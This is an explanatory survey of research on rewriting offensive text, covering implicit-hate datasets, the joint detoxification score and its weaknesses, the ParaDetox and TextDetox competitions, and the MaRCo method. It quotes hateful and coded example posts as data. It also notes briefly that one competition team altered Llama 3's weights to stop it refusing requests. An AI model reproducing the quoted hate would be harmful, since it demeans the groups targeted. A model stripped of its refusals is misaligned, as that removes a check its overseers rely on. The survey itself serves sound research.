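# Rewriting sarcasm, coded hate and other implicit toxicity with prompted language models

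## What implicit toxicity is and how rewrites are graded

Text detoxification means rewriting an offensive message to remove the offence while keeping the rest of its meaning. Researchers treat it as a kind of style transfer, in which a program changes a text's style, such as its formality, but keeps its content. The usual motive is moderation. A platform that only detects abuse can do little except delete it, which also removes any complaint or argument in the message. A rewriting program could instead offer the author a cleaner version. TextDetox, a research initiative that covers 15 languages, gives the example "What the hell are you doing, you absolute idiot? Get out of my sight!", which becomes "What are you doing? Please leave."

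One way to build a rewriter is to fine-tune a language model on parallel data, which pairs each toxic sentence with a non-toxic version, often written by crowd workers. Fine-tuning further trains a model that already handles language, making it more likely to produce the human-written version of each toxic input. The model learns the kinds of edits the pairs contain, so if most of the toxicity in them is profanity or open insult, it mostly learns to rewrite those.

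A prompted model is a general language model that has been instruction-tuned (trained to carry out written requests) but not trained specifically for detoxification. It receives the toxic text with a request to detoxify it and sometimes a few worked examples. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, used a fine-tuned mT0 model as a competition baseline, along with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were only prompted. A prompted model's general training data includes irony, stereotypes and slang, so it should handle insults without swear words better than a fine-tuned model, but it hasn't been trained to change as little of the text as possible.

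### Offence without offensive words

Explicit toxicity is expressed in recognisable words, such as profanity, slurs and direct insults. In one pair from the English dataset *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), replacing a single word removes the insult, so that "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes "so why would anyone believe this person?" Implicit toxicity is offence that the reader has to infer. In an invented example, a colleague who writes "You finished on time, should I call the newspapers?" has insulted someone without using a word that any filter would stop.

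A post can also contain rude words without being offensive. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), a study of what biased remarks imply, includes a post that praises a music video with a strong swear word and is labelled "not offensive".

Most of the available data concerns implicit hate, which is narrower than implicit toxicity. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate as coded or indirect speech that belittles people for their race, gender, cultural identity or another protected trait. The newspaper remark falls outside that definition, so these datasets cover veiled prejudice better than everyday sarcasm between individuals. The paper's six categories, with the number of tweets in each, are as follows.

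| Category | How the offence works | Tweets at first | Tweets after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casts the majority as the real victim of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 (24.2%) |
| Incitement to violence | Flaunts the power of the in-group or praises hate groups and their ideologies | 1,176 | 1,269 (20.0%) |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Ties a group to crime, terrorism or another bad trait, or denies historical facts | 1,032 | 1,133 (17.9%) |
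| Inferiority language | Implies that one group is worth less than another | 241 | 863 (13.6%) |
| Irony | Demeans a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 134 | 797 (12.6%) |
| Threats and intimidation | Hints at harm or at the loss of rights and opportunities | 57 | 666 (10.5%) |
| Other | | 58 | 80 (1.2%) |

The categories can overlap, and they describe what a message does to its target, not how it hides the offence. Sarcasm, stereotypes and dog whistles hide it in different places.

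A sarcastic statement is harmless when read literally, and the reader has to see that the writer cannot mean it. One tweet in the irony category, "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", mocks the company for supposedly hiring only foreigners. A rewriter has to recover that complaint, then judge whether a plain version, perhaps that Disney should hire more Americans, is harmless enough to keep.

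A sentence can assume a stereotype without stating it. Sap and colleagues give the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which makes little sense unless the reader assumes that women are less qualified. Some stereotypes sound like compliments, so a check for negative sentiment will miss them.

A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent meaning for most readers and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. Readers who don't already know the code can rarely infer the second meaning from the sentence, so separate datasets collect these expressions. Coded symbols are similar. For example, the triple brackets in "(((they)))" mark the people referred to as Jewish. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had labelled harmless and found coded symbols in 15 of them. Extremist groups value such language because it lets them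 deny what they meant.

Other papers classify implicit toxicity differently. *Cracking the Code* (2025) sorts implicit hate by the device that encodes it (irony, metaphor, pun, argot, abbreviation or idiom) and finds all six in both Chinese and English data. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) proposes shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds, arguing that one detection method cannot suit them all. It also reports that large language models still have a limited understanding of sarcasm.

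### Three datasets of hidden meaning

To build the Latent Hatred corpus, ElSherief and colleagues gathered about 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of prominent US hate groups, dated 2015 to 2017. They filtered out explicit material with a classifier and two keyword lists. Three crowd workers then labelled each tweet in a sample, and the majority vote gave 933 explicitly hateful, 4,909 implicitly hateful and 13,291 harmless tweets. (The stated total is 19,112, although those counts add up to 19,133, and a summary table gives 22,584 for the whole corpus.)

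Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time on the finer categories, so three trained research assistants did the labeling instead. They discarded the tweets they judged harmless, which left 4,153, only 3% of them irony. To fill the small categories, the team added tweets that a classifier had flagged as likely matches and posts from two older datasets, bringing the total to 6,346. The percentages in the table therefore describe a set balanced for training and are a poor guide to how often hate groups are sarcastic. Two annotators also wrote down the target group and the implied statement for each of the 6,346 posts.

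That last step follows the method of Social Bias Frames, which is older and larger. Sap and colleagues collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and asked three workers about each one. Workers first judged whether the post was offensive, whether its author intended offence, and whether it was lewd. If it might be offensive, they said whether it targeted a group, and which one. They then wrote the stereotype as a short sentence, such as "women are less qualified", and said whether the author seemed to belong to the group. This produced about 150,000 annotations and 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and an implication. Pairs of workers gave the same answer 82% of the time on average, but the pool came from the United States and Canada and was 82% White, which matters when judging what offends whom. The collection is also only partly implicit, since it includes tweets that earlier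 researchers had found by searching for slurs.

The written-out implication is the useful part for a rewriter because it is what the rewrite has to remove. A sentence can lose several words and still carry the same implication, and a judge who has the written implication can check for that directly.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write its data. Each prompt was a set of either hateful or benign example sentences about one of 13 minority groups, which GPT-3 continued. The dataset has 274,186 statements, about half from hateful prompts and half from benign ones. For 14,174 of them, a second program steered GPT-3 word by word towards text that a toxicity classifier would get wrong.

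The 98.2% of ToxiGen usually quoted as implicit is the share of all its statements, benign ones included, that contain no swear word or slur from a profanity list. The toxic and benign labels also call for some caution, because they record which prompt produced a statement. As a check, three people rated each of 792 statements. In a separate comparison, raters agreed with the toxic label for 67.7% of statements from ordinary generation and 40.3% of those from steered generation. A test on the raw "toxic" half will therefore include a fair number of harmless sentences, and the rewriter will probably return some of them unchanged.

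### The joint score

Detoxification research grades most rewrites automatically, with a joint score usually written J:

J = non-toxicity × similarity × fluency

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the factors are multiplied so that a low score on any one of them lowers the total. For example, the output "Good morning" is clean and fluent, but its total is low because it bears no resemblance to the input. Logacheva and colleagues computed J this way in 2022, and the competitions that followed kept the formula but changed the models used to compute it. In PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, the organisers calculated the product for each sentence and averaged the results over the test set.

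| Factor | ParaDetox, 2022 | TextDetox 2024 | TextDetox 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | Share of outputs that a RoBERTa toxicity classifier passes | Probability from an XLM-R toxicity classifier that the output is non-toxic | A newer XLM-R classifier, with the input and a human rewrite as comparisons |
| Similarity | Closeness of input and output as sentence embeddings | The same, with LaBSE embeddings | LaBSE closeness to the input and to the human rewrite, as a weighted sum |
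| Fluency | Share of outputs that a grammar classifier accepts | ChrF: overlap of character sequences with a human rewrite | XCOMET, a translation metric that takes input, output and human rewrite |

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how toxic a text is. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction.

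The safeguard works on overt abuse. Logacheva and colleagues scored a "rewriter" that only copied its input, and it got 0.02 for non-toxicity, 1.00 for similarity and 0.91 for fluency, so its J was 0.02. A veiled insult can reverse the outcome. For example, "For someone from your village, you write surprisingly well" could be rewritten as "You write well". All the scores below are invented for illustration.

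| Output | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insult, unchanged | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The real rewrite | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The classifier finds no offensive word in the original and scores it as clean, so the measure favors leaving the text unchanged. A copy gets a perfect similarity score, while a real rewrite gets a lower one because it removed the insult.

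This all depends on the classifier missing the insult, and there is good evidence that classifiers of this generation often do. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested two on the Latent Hatred tweets. The classifiers scored a random hateful tweet as more toxic than a random harmless one 60% and 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Fine-tuning on ToxiGen raised these rates only to 67% and 66%.

Something like this reversal has happened even with explicit toxicity. In the 2024 competition, copying the input scored 0.061 in English but 0.287 in German and 0.294 in Arabic. Since the other two factors cannot exceed 1, the classifier must have given the unchanged German insults an average non-toxicity of at least 0.287. One of the organisers' baselines, which translated each text into English, detoxified it and translated it back, scored lower than copying in both German (0.233) and Arabic (0.206).

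The 2025 version of J fixes part of this. It gives zero to an output more toxic than the input, which doesn't penalize exact copies, and full marks for non-toxicity to an output that scores at least as non-toxic as the human rewrite. The larger change is that similarity now depends partly on the human rewrite. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) tested weights of 0.4 for similarity to the input and 0.6 for similarity to the human rewrite.

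Suppose the human version in the invented example is "You write well". The copy's similarity falls to 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85, and its J falls to about 0.77 if fluency stays at 0.95. A rewrite identical to the human version gets a similarity of 0.90, the full non-toxicity score and a J of about 0.86, so it correctly ranks above the copy. But a good rewrite in different words, with a similarity of 0.75 to both texts, gets a J of 0.71 and still ranks below the copy.

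Agreement with human judges is another weakness. Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between J and the joint score that people gave. Protasov and colleagues, using nine languages and the outputs of 20 systems, found that the 2024 formula agreed with people less well than either revised version they tried. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a competition entry, credits the revised fluency factor with near-perfect correlation with human judgement, but Protasov and colleagues measured weak to moderate correlations. When they used language models as judges of toxicity, the models' ratings matched human opinion better than the revised classifier score did in most languages. All of this evidence comes from competition data with explicit toxicity, so it leaves open how well language models would spot an insult like the one about the village.

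### Errors that a single number hides

Two rewrites with the same J can fail in opposite ways, so it helps to name the failures.

Missed toxicity is an error in which the rewrite still carries the offensive meaning. The most obvious case is an insult left unchanged, but a model can also change every word and keep the implication, as in "People from your village seldom write this well".

A spurious edit changes harmless content or tone. Logacheva and colleagues give the example of a sentence that used a swear word to call several national economies "still" worthless. An older rewriting system changed this to say they were "still intact", removing the writer's opinion along with the offence. Some of the crowd workers also made spurious edits, replacing neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. An over-polite rewrite is a spurious edit that replaces legitimate anger with courtesy,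 such as turning a tenant's furious account of a broken boiler into a gentle enquiry.

Some toxic texts have no good rewrite. *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) calls a text non-detoxifiable when its toxicity can't be removed without changing its meaning, and the system it describes adds a warning to its output for such texts. Logacheva and colleagues gave their workers a button to decline rewriting them, and offer "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" as an example. Such texts are common in some sources. For the Japanese part of the 2025 data, an annotator went through 3,488 sentences to get 600 rewrites, and most of the rejected sentences were entirely toxic.

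Implicit hate probably contains a larger share of sentences that can't be made harmless without losing their meaning, because the prejudice is so often the whole point. One Latent Hatred example reads "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white". Without the racial claim, it says only that some places are pleasant to live in. The organisers of the 2024 competition kept to explicit toxicity partly because of this difficulty. No rewrite of such a sentence can deserve a high J, because it would either keep the hate or lose the meaning. Declining to rewrite it is therefore not a mistake. Declining to rewrite the tenant's complaint would be a false refusal, because the request is legitimate and the complaint still contains a usable message once the anger is removed.

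## ParaDetox and the TextDetox shared tasks: rewriters trained on profanity

ParaDetox was one of the first parallel datasets for detoxification. Researchers later copied its collection method in other languages, and those datasets supplied the training and test sentences for two international competitions. The choice of which English sentences to keep in ParaDetox therefore still affects what many trained rewriters can do.

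### How crowd workers built ParaDetox

Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and the comments published for the Jigsaw toxicity-detection contest. They chose sentences of 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a classifier marked as toxic with a confidence above 0.8. This filter tended to exclude veiled insults, which such classifiers often score as harmless. Crowd workers then processed the sentences in three tasks.

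1. Three workers received each sentence and rewrote it so that it no longer sounded offensive but meant the same. A worker who declined could give a reason: the text was meaningless, it was not offensive, or removing the offence would change the meaning.
2. Workers compared each rewrite with its original and answered whether the two meant the same.
3. Workers read the rewrites that had passed and answered whether they contained "offenses or swear words".

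Three to five workers answered each checking question. The team combined the answers with a method that gives more weight to workers who usually agree with others, and dropped any result with a confidence of 90% or less. Workers earned money for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for declining to write one only if a second worker agreed.

Of the 21,000 sentences, 12,610 received at least one accepted rewrite, for a total of 20,437 rewrites. About 71% of the Reddit sentences and 66% of the Twitter sentences received one, but only 44% of those from Jigsaw did.

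Some of the rejected sentences were gibberish or pure abuse, and others were implicitly toxic. Workers rejected "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives" and "as anyone with half a brain would do" because the content itself was toxic, but rejected "you people complete lack morals" because they judged it not toxic. ParaDetox had no rule against implicit toxicity, but a veiled insult could be left out of the dataset if the classifier missed it, if the workers didn't see it, or if they saw it and found no non-toxic content to keep.

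### What the edits taught BART

The workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, counting a run of adjacent words as one change, although nobody had told them to edit lightly. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.4. In one typical pair, "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" became "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty". In another, "delete the page and shut up" became "delete the page".

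The team also counted how many edits only removed or replaced a common swear word. The paper's table puts the share at about 28% for Reddit, 22% for Twitter and 3% for Jigsaw, though its text gives 22% for Reddit and 30% for Twitter. The count used a short list of swear words, so it probably missed changes such as "idiots" to "people". Workers also corrected spelling and punctuation, which added edits unrelated to offence. The true share of detoxifying edits that change a single rude word is therefore likely to be higher.

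Logacheva and colleagues measured how closely each system's output matched the wording of the human rewrites, using a 0-to-100 overlap score called BLEU. Copying the input scored 53.9. Delete, a baseline that only removes listed swear words, scored 61.2, and their own trained model scored 64.5. They explain Delete's good result by noting that the workers who wrote the rewrites often did the same thing.

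The team fine-tuned BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another, on 11,939 of the sentences. They kept 671 for testing, after checking by hand that each had a workable rewrite. BART reached a joint score (J) of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the human rewrites, 0.62 for the two best older systems and 0.46 for Delete. Without fine-tuning, BART mostly copied its input and scored 0.01. With only 1,000 training examples, it scored 0.62, which suggests that it learns a fairly small set of edits from the dataset.

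Six language-processing researchers then judged outputs for 200 test sentences. They rated 76% of BART's outputs as non-toxic, faithful and fluent together, compared with 37% for the next best older system and 21% for Delete. On toxicity alone, BART did worse than two older systems, with 83% of its outputs passing against 93% or slightly more for the others. But it kept the meaning in 92.5% of cases, while the other two each did so in less than half. A model that learns to change very little will sometimes leave the offence in, and BART did so in about one output in six on this test set of explicitly toxic sentences.

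The model tends to replace harsh words with milder ones. It changed "Your types of examples are idiotic" to "Your types of examples are not good", and "To suggest otherwise is stupidly inflammatory" to "To suggest otherwise is inappropriate". The sarcastic colleague's "should I call the newspapers?" has no harsh word to replace, and few of the training pairs would show a model how to rewrite it.

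### Deletion and rephrasing in nine languages

Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, collected similar data in German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, and combined it with existing data in English, Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. This time they deliberately accepted only vulgar or profane language and left out deep insults and hatred towards people or groups.

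Even so, many candidate sentences had no good rewrite. Annotators could detoxify only 1,103 of 3,521 German sentences and 1,000 of 2,995 Amharic ones. The Chinese team detoxified a much larger share, 1,000 of 1,380, probably because it had first selected comments in which listed toxic words made up less than half of the text.

To find out how people had detoxified the sentences, the researchers gave 1,000 pairs in each language to GPT-4 and asked it to describe briefly how the toxic text had become the clean one. They then sorted the answers by type of edit.

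| Language | Deleted | Rephrased | Inserted new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Hindi | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| Amharic | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| German | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Ukrainian | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| Arabic | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| English | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Russian | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Chinese | 14% | 84% | 2% |

The rephrasing category includes swapping one word for another, so its high numbers don't necessarily show deeper rewriting. The researchers conclude that small local edits are generally enough.

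They also grouped the toxic sentences in each language into three clusters by tone and style. In English, one cluster was vulgar and hostile, and removing the profanity mostly fixed it. Another was informal and playful, and needed only slight changes. The third was condescending, sometimes with gender or racial bias, and needed more substantial rephrasing. So even a dataset chosen for its profanity contains some offence that deleting words won't remove.

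GPT-4 first described a new sentence, and the description determined which cluster the sentence belonged to. GPT-4 then received a prompt with an explanation and an example of how to detoxify sentences in that cluster. This cluster prompt had an average J of 0.331 over the nine languages, slightly above the 0.324 for a prompt with ordinary examples. Delete scored 0.302, and a multilingual relative of BART fine-tuned on the human-written pairs scored 0.282, though it had only 400 training pairs per language. In English, BART trained on the full ParaDetox data scored 0.506, ahead of the ordinary prompt (0.475) and the cluster prompt (0.326).

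### The explicit-only rule

PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, ran the TextDetox shared task with nine languages in 2024 and fifteen in 2025. Every team worked on the same test sentences, 600 per language.

The 2024 PAN rules admit only explicit toxicity, defined as obvious obscene or rude words in a text that still has meaningful neutral content. They exclude sarcasm, passive aggressiveness and direct hatred of a group where no neutral content can be found, because the organisers think it's hard to rewrite such texts so that the intent really becomes harmless. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) gives a more mechanical version of the rule, which requires a sample to contain a string of characters that people commonly regard as vulgar or profane.

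The reason fits group hatred better than sarcasm, because group hatred often leaves a rewriter nothing to keep. A sarcastic remark often contains something worth keeping, such as the complaint about Disney's hiring. The difficulty with sarcasm is working out what the writer meant, and the rule sets both problems aside.

The 2025 competition kept the restriction, excluding sarcasm, coded hate speech and passive-aggressive wording, according to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*. Dementieva and colleagues' overview of that year's task describes how the team used a language model to sort forum comments for the new Hebrew data into explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive and inoffensive, and kept only the explicit ones. The Hinglish data (Hindi mixed with English), however, drew on posts that earlier researchers had labelled "covertly aggressive" as well as openly aggressive ones, so some veiled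 hostility may have got in.

In 2025 the organisers made one helpful change to the instructions, telling annotators to rephrase wherever they could and to delete toxic words only as a last resort. But *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) still defines toxic language as text with vulgar or profane content, and tests on the same fifteen languages.

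### How prompted models ranked

In 2024 the organisers ranked the teams twice, first by automatic J and then by human judgement. For the human ranking, crowd workers assessed 100 texts per language on toxicity, meaning and fluency, and the organisers multiplied the three results. The table lists some entries in order of human score.

| Entry | Method | Automatic J, all | Human J, all | Automatic J, English | Human J, English |
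|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.711 | 0.885 |
| SomethingAwful | Prompted Llama 3, with fine-tuned mT0 for Amharic | 0.431 | 0.774 | 0.522 | 0.864 |
| SmurfCat | Fine-tuned mT0 | 0.523 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.832 |
| VitalyProtasov | Fine-tuned mT0 | 0.445 | 0.723 | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| nikita.sushko | Fine-tuned mT0 | 0.465 | 0.712 | 0.553 | 0.702 |
| erehulka | Prompted Llama 3 | 0.435 | 0.708 | 0.543 | 0.879 |
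| mkrisnai | Prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.324 | 0.681 | 0.475 | 0.890 |
| cake | Prompted Kimi | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.408 | 0.907 |
| Delete | Word list | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

Fine-tuned models led the automatic ranking, but a mostly prompted entry came first in the human one. That team had altered Llama 3's weights to stop it refusing requests. The two rankings differ even more in English, where the Kimi entry scored below Delete on the automatic measure but came first with the human judges, ahead of the human-written rewrites. Six of the seven best English entries by human judgement were prompted models, and the best fine-tuned mT0 came eighth. With only 100 texts, a gap of 0.02 means little, but the gap between prompted models and Delete is far too large to be chance.

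One cause of the disagreement is the automatic fluency factor, which in 2024 measured overlap with the human rewrite, so a model that rephrased freely scored lower even when its output read naturally. Kimi's English outputs scored 0.54 on this factor and SmurfCat's 0.71, although the crowd workers found Kimi's slightly more fluent. SmurfCat also generated several candidates and chose between them using the competition's own toxicity and similarity models, which would raise its automatic score whether or not readers preferred the result. In Chinese, the toxicity classifier was also unreliable. It gave the human rewrites an average non-toxicity score of 0.27, while the crowd workers gave them 0.96.

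Prompted models did not always perform well. Human judges gave one prompted Llama 3 entry 0.74 in English but 0.07 in Amharic, and Kimi fell to 0.34 in Hindi. Fine-tuned models usually scored more consistently across languages.

The 2025 competition had no new human ranking. Instead, the organisers trained a small Llama model on the 2024 human ratings to judge toxicity and meaning. The next table gives average J for the nine languages with training pairs and for the six new ones without them.

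| Entry | Automatic, nine languages | Model judge, nine languages | Automatic, six new | Model judge, six new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| MetaDetox (prompted DeepSeek) | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |
| GemDetox (fine-tuned Gemma 3) | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
| Fine-tuned mT0 baseline | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| Prompted GPT-4 baseline | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
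| Prompted o3-mini baseline | 0.562 | 0.676 | 0.484 | 0.559 |
| Delete | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.525 |

Dementieva and colleagues conclude from the baselines that a plain prompt isn't enough, and that good detoxification needs either fine-tuning or more advanced prompting. MetaDetox used advanced prompting without fine-tuning. It had DeepSeek reason step by step from examples and write several versions, then picked one by its similarity and toxicity scores. In English, the order of the baselines depended on the evaluation method, in the same way as in 2024. mT0 scored higher than o3-mini on the automatic measure (0.727 to 0.688) but lower with the model judge (0.843 to 0.893).

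On explicit toxicity, a well-prompted model can match or beat a fine-tuned one in English, but simple prompts do worse in several other languages. This ranking is a poor guide to performance on implicit toxicity, partly because the rules excluded most of it. The judging method is another reason. The 2024 judges saw the original and the rewrite side by side and chose the more offensive one, so a rewrite that dropped a swear word but kept an insinuation could still earn full marks for toxicity. Delete, which only removes words on a list, also beat a fine-tuned mT5 baseline in the overall human ranking, 0.560 to 0.541, which suggests that the offence was mostly in those words.

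### Listing the toxic words in the prompt

El Attar and colleagues combined the word-based approach with prompting. Their program searches each sentence for entries from a list of toxic expressions and copies the matches into the instruction as words for the model to remove. The lists cover all fifteen competition languages and range from 133 expressions for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian.

The lists raised average J for every model tested. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 0.15 to 0.32 and GPT-4.1-mini from 0.33 to 0.41. Among the fine-tuned models, mT5 rose from 0.26 to 0.35 and the best version of Aya-101 from 0.42 to 0.45.

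Part of the gain for the prompted models may have another cause. The plain prompt instructed the model only to detoxify the sentence, while the prompt with the list also told it to keep the meaning and style similar. For GPT-4.1-mini, similarity to the input rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and overlap with the human rewrite from 0.50 to 0.63, but non-toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The model edited less and left more toxicity, yet its J score rose.

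Such a list misses the taunt in the paper's own illustration. The input calls someone a Nazi and a swear word, then asks "how is that IP banning working out for you?" The program finds the two insults, and the detoxified output is the question alone, which still reads as a taunt. For a sentence that is sarcastic from the start, the search would usually find nothing, and the model would get an empty list.

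### The case for a narrow scope, and its cost

Profanity is a sensible starting point. People can agree on whether a sentence contains a swear word, whereas the crowd workers who labelled the Latent Hatred tweets seldom agreed on the finer categories. Removing a swear word also usually leaves the argument intact. This matters because *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* warns that heavy-handed rewriting could silence minorities who use online platforms for political dissent. The paper says that subtle toxicity is just as dangerous as the open kind, but defends excluding it as a way to divide a large problem into manageable steps.

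Its own error analysis supports part of that defence. The authors read 150 outputs in each language and found the definition of toxicity most troublesome in Hebrew, where they say the test data mixed explicit insults with political disapproval and partisan hatred. Because the definition was unclear, models often removed legitimate political criticism from some sentences and left implicit hostility in others. A clearer definition should reduce the first kind of error but not the second, because a real platform would still have to handle posts with implicit hostility.

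The same analysis found insults that the model had only made milder. It replaced a sexist slur in a French sentence and a vulgar insult in an Italian one with "idiots". Both outputs pass a check for strong profanity but still insult their readers.

The main drawback is that researchers discarded the examples a rewriter would need to learn to handle anything besides profanity. The Hebrew team identified the implicitly offensive comments in its data, then dropped them. For French, the organisers had a language model judge which sentences could be detoxified and passed only those to the annotator. Both choices made the data cleaner but removed cases where the right edit is hard to find.

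There is little other parallel data to fill the gap. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues name only one other English detoxification corpus besides ParaDetox, *APPDIA* (Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani, 2022). It covers offensive conversations on social media, and its rewriter is "discourse-aware", meaning it considers how pieces of text relate to each other. That suits subtler offence better than the ParaDetox format, which gives the model one short sentence without context. For example, "Should I call the newspapers?" could be a friendly joke after good news or an insult after a late report, and a rewriter would need the rest of the conversation to distinguish them.

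## MaRCo: finding subtle offence with models trained on overt abuse

A rewriter can also learn without pairs of toxic comments and harmless rewrites. Individual comments labelled toxic or harmless are far easier to find, and a program can compare the two kinds to learn which words go with abuse. But most of the toxic comments are openly abusive, so it isn't obvious that what the program learns would apply to insinuation. *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this. Its program, MaRCo ("Mask and Replace with Context"), uses neither pairs nor prompts. The models are tiny by current standards, but the experiment shows the uses and limits of learning from overt abuse.

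### Hiding words and refilling the gaps

MaRCo uses three copies of a small BART model. Hallinan and colleagues left the first unchanged, trained the second on 1 million comments that no annotator had called toxic, and trained the third on 100,000 that more than half of the annotators had called toxic. All the comments came from Jigsaw's collection of reader comments on news articles. Both trained copies learned to restore comments that had been corrupted at random, so the second became good at guessing missing words in civil comments and the third in abusive ones.

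To find suspicious words, MaRCo hides each word of a sentence in turn. The non-toxic model and the toxic model each give a probability for every word that could fill the gap. If P⁺ and P⁻ are these two distributions, the distance between them is

d = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts words drawn from the other, and is zero when the two match. MaRCo divides each word's distance by the sentence's average and masks every word that scores above 1.2. Because the threshold depends on the average, nearly every sentence, even a harmless one, has some word above it.

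The paper calls this distance the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the standard version compares each distribution with their mixture, M = ½(P⁺ + P⁻):

JSD = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ M)

The standard formula can't exceed about 0.69, while the printed one has no upper limit. Suppose only two words could fill a gap, and one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives the reverse. The printed formula gives 1.76 and the standard one 0.37. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, the results are 4.50 and 0.64. Under the printed formula, a sharp disagreement over one slur can raise the sentence's average so much that a milder word isn't masked.

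MaRCo then writes the sentence again from the start, choosing each word from the probabilities

softmax(z + α₁·z⁺ − α₂·z⁻)

Here z is the unmodified model's set of scores for all possible next words, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the non-toxic and toxic models. The unmodified model receives the original sentence and tends to copy it, while the other two receive the masked version. The weights α₁ and α₂ control how much the non-toxic and toxic models' scores can make the output differ from the original, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

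In the paper's lead example, MaRCo rewrites "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person" so that it ends with "talk like a good person". Invented scores can illustrate how this works. Suppose the unmodified model scores "white" 5 points above "good", the non-toxic model scores "good" 1 point above "white", and the toxic model scores "white" 2 points above "good". If the non-toxic and toxic models each have a weight of 2, the total for "white" relative to "good" is 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, so "good" replaces it. If those two models each scored "white" 1 point above "good", their effects would cancel and "white" would stay.

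### The tests against CondBERT and ParaGeDi

Hallinan and colleagues compared MaRCo with two programs from *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021). CondBERT gives each word a fixed toxicity weight, masks the most toxic ones and has the language model BERT fill the gaps. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence while a second model steers the wording away from a toxic style. All three programs learned about toxicity from the same Jigsaw data, in which the toxicity is overt.

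The first test set contains 298 quotes from Microaggressions.com, a blog where people report remarks that slighted them. A microaggression is a comment or act that subtly and often unconsciously expresses prejudice towards a member of a marginalised group. Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019) annotated 1,300 posts from the same site for *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* and judged only 26 to be purely overt aggression. A second set contains 114 offensive posts from a microaggressions forum, taken from Social Bias Frames.

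The third and largest set has 2,011 hateful entries from DynaHate, which Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning from the Worst*. Twenty trained annotators wrote entries to fool a hate classifier, and the researchers retrained it after each of four rounds. An entry can be hard to detect without being subtle. Of about 15,000 hateful entries with a recorded type, 66% are explicit attacks or insults and only 23% are "animosity", the category for implicit or subtle abuse.

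| Test set | Measure | Original | MaRCo | CondBERT | ParaGeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggression quotes | Toxicity | 0.272 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.172 |
| | Similarity | | 0.954 | 0.964 | 0.929 |
| Social Bias Frames | Toxicity | 0.344 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.192 |
| | Similarity | | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| DynaHate | Toxicity | 0.578 | 0.277 | 0.293 | 0.323 |
| | Similarity | | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.912 |

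The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a classifier run by Google's Jigsaw unit. MaRCo has the lowest score on every set, but its lead over CondBERT is only 0.007 on the microaggressions and 0.004 on Social Bias Frames. The tuning was also uneven. The researchers tried 648 combinations of settings for MaRCo on each of these two sets and chose the best by automatic scores on separate validation data, but they tried only two settings for CondBERT. They also turned off ParaGeDi's usual step of generating several rewrites and picking one.

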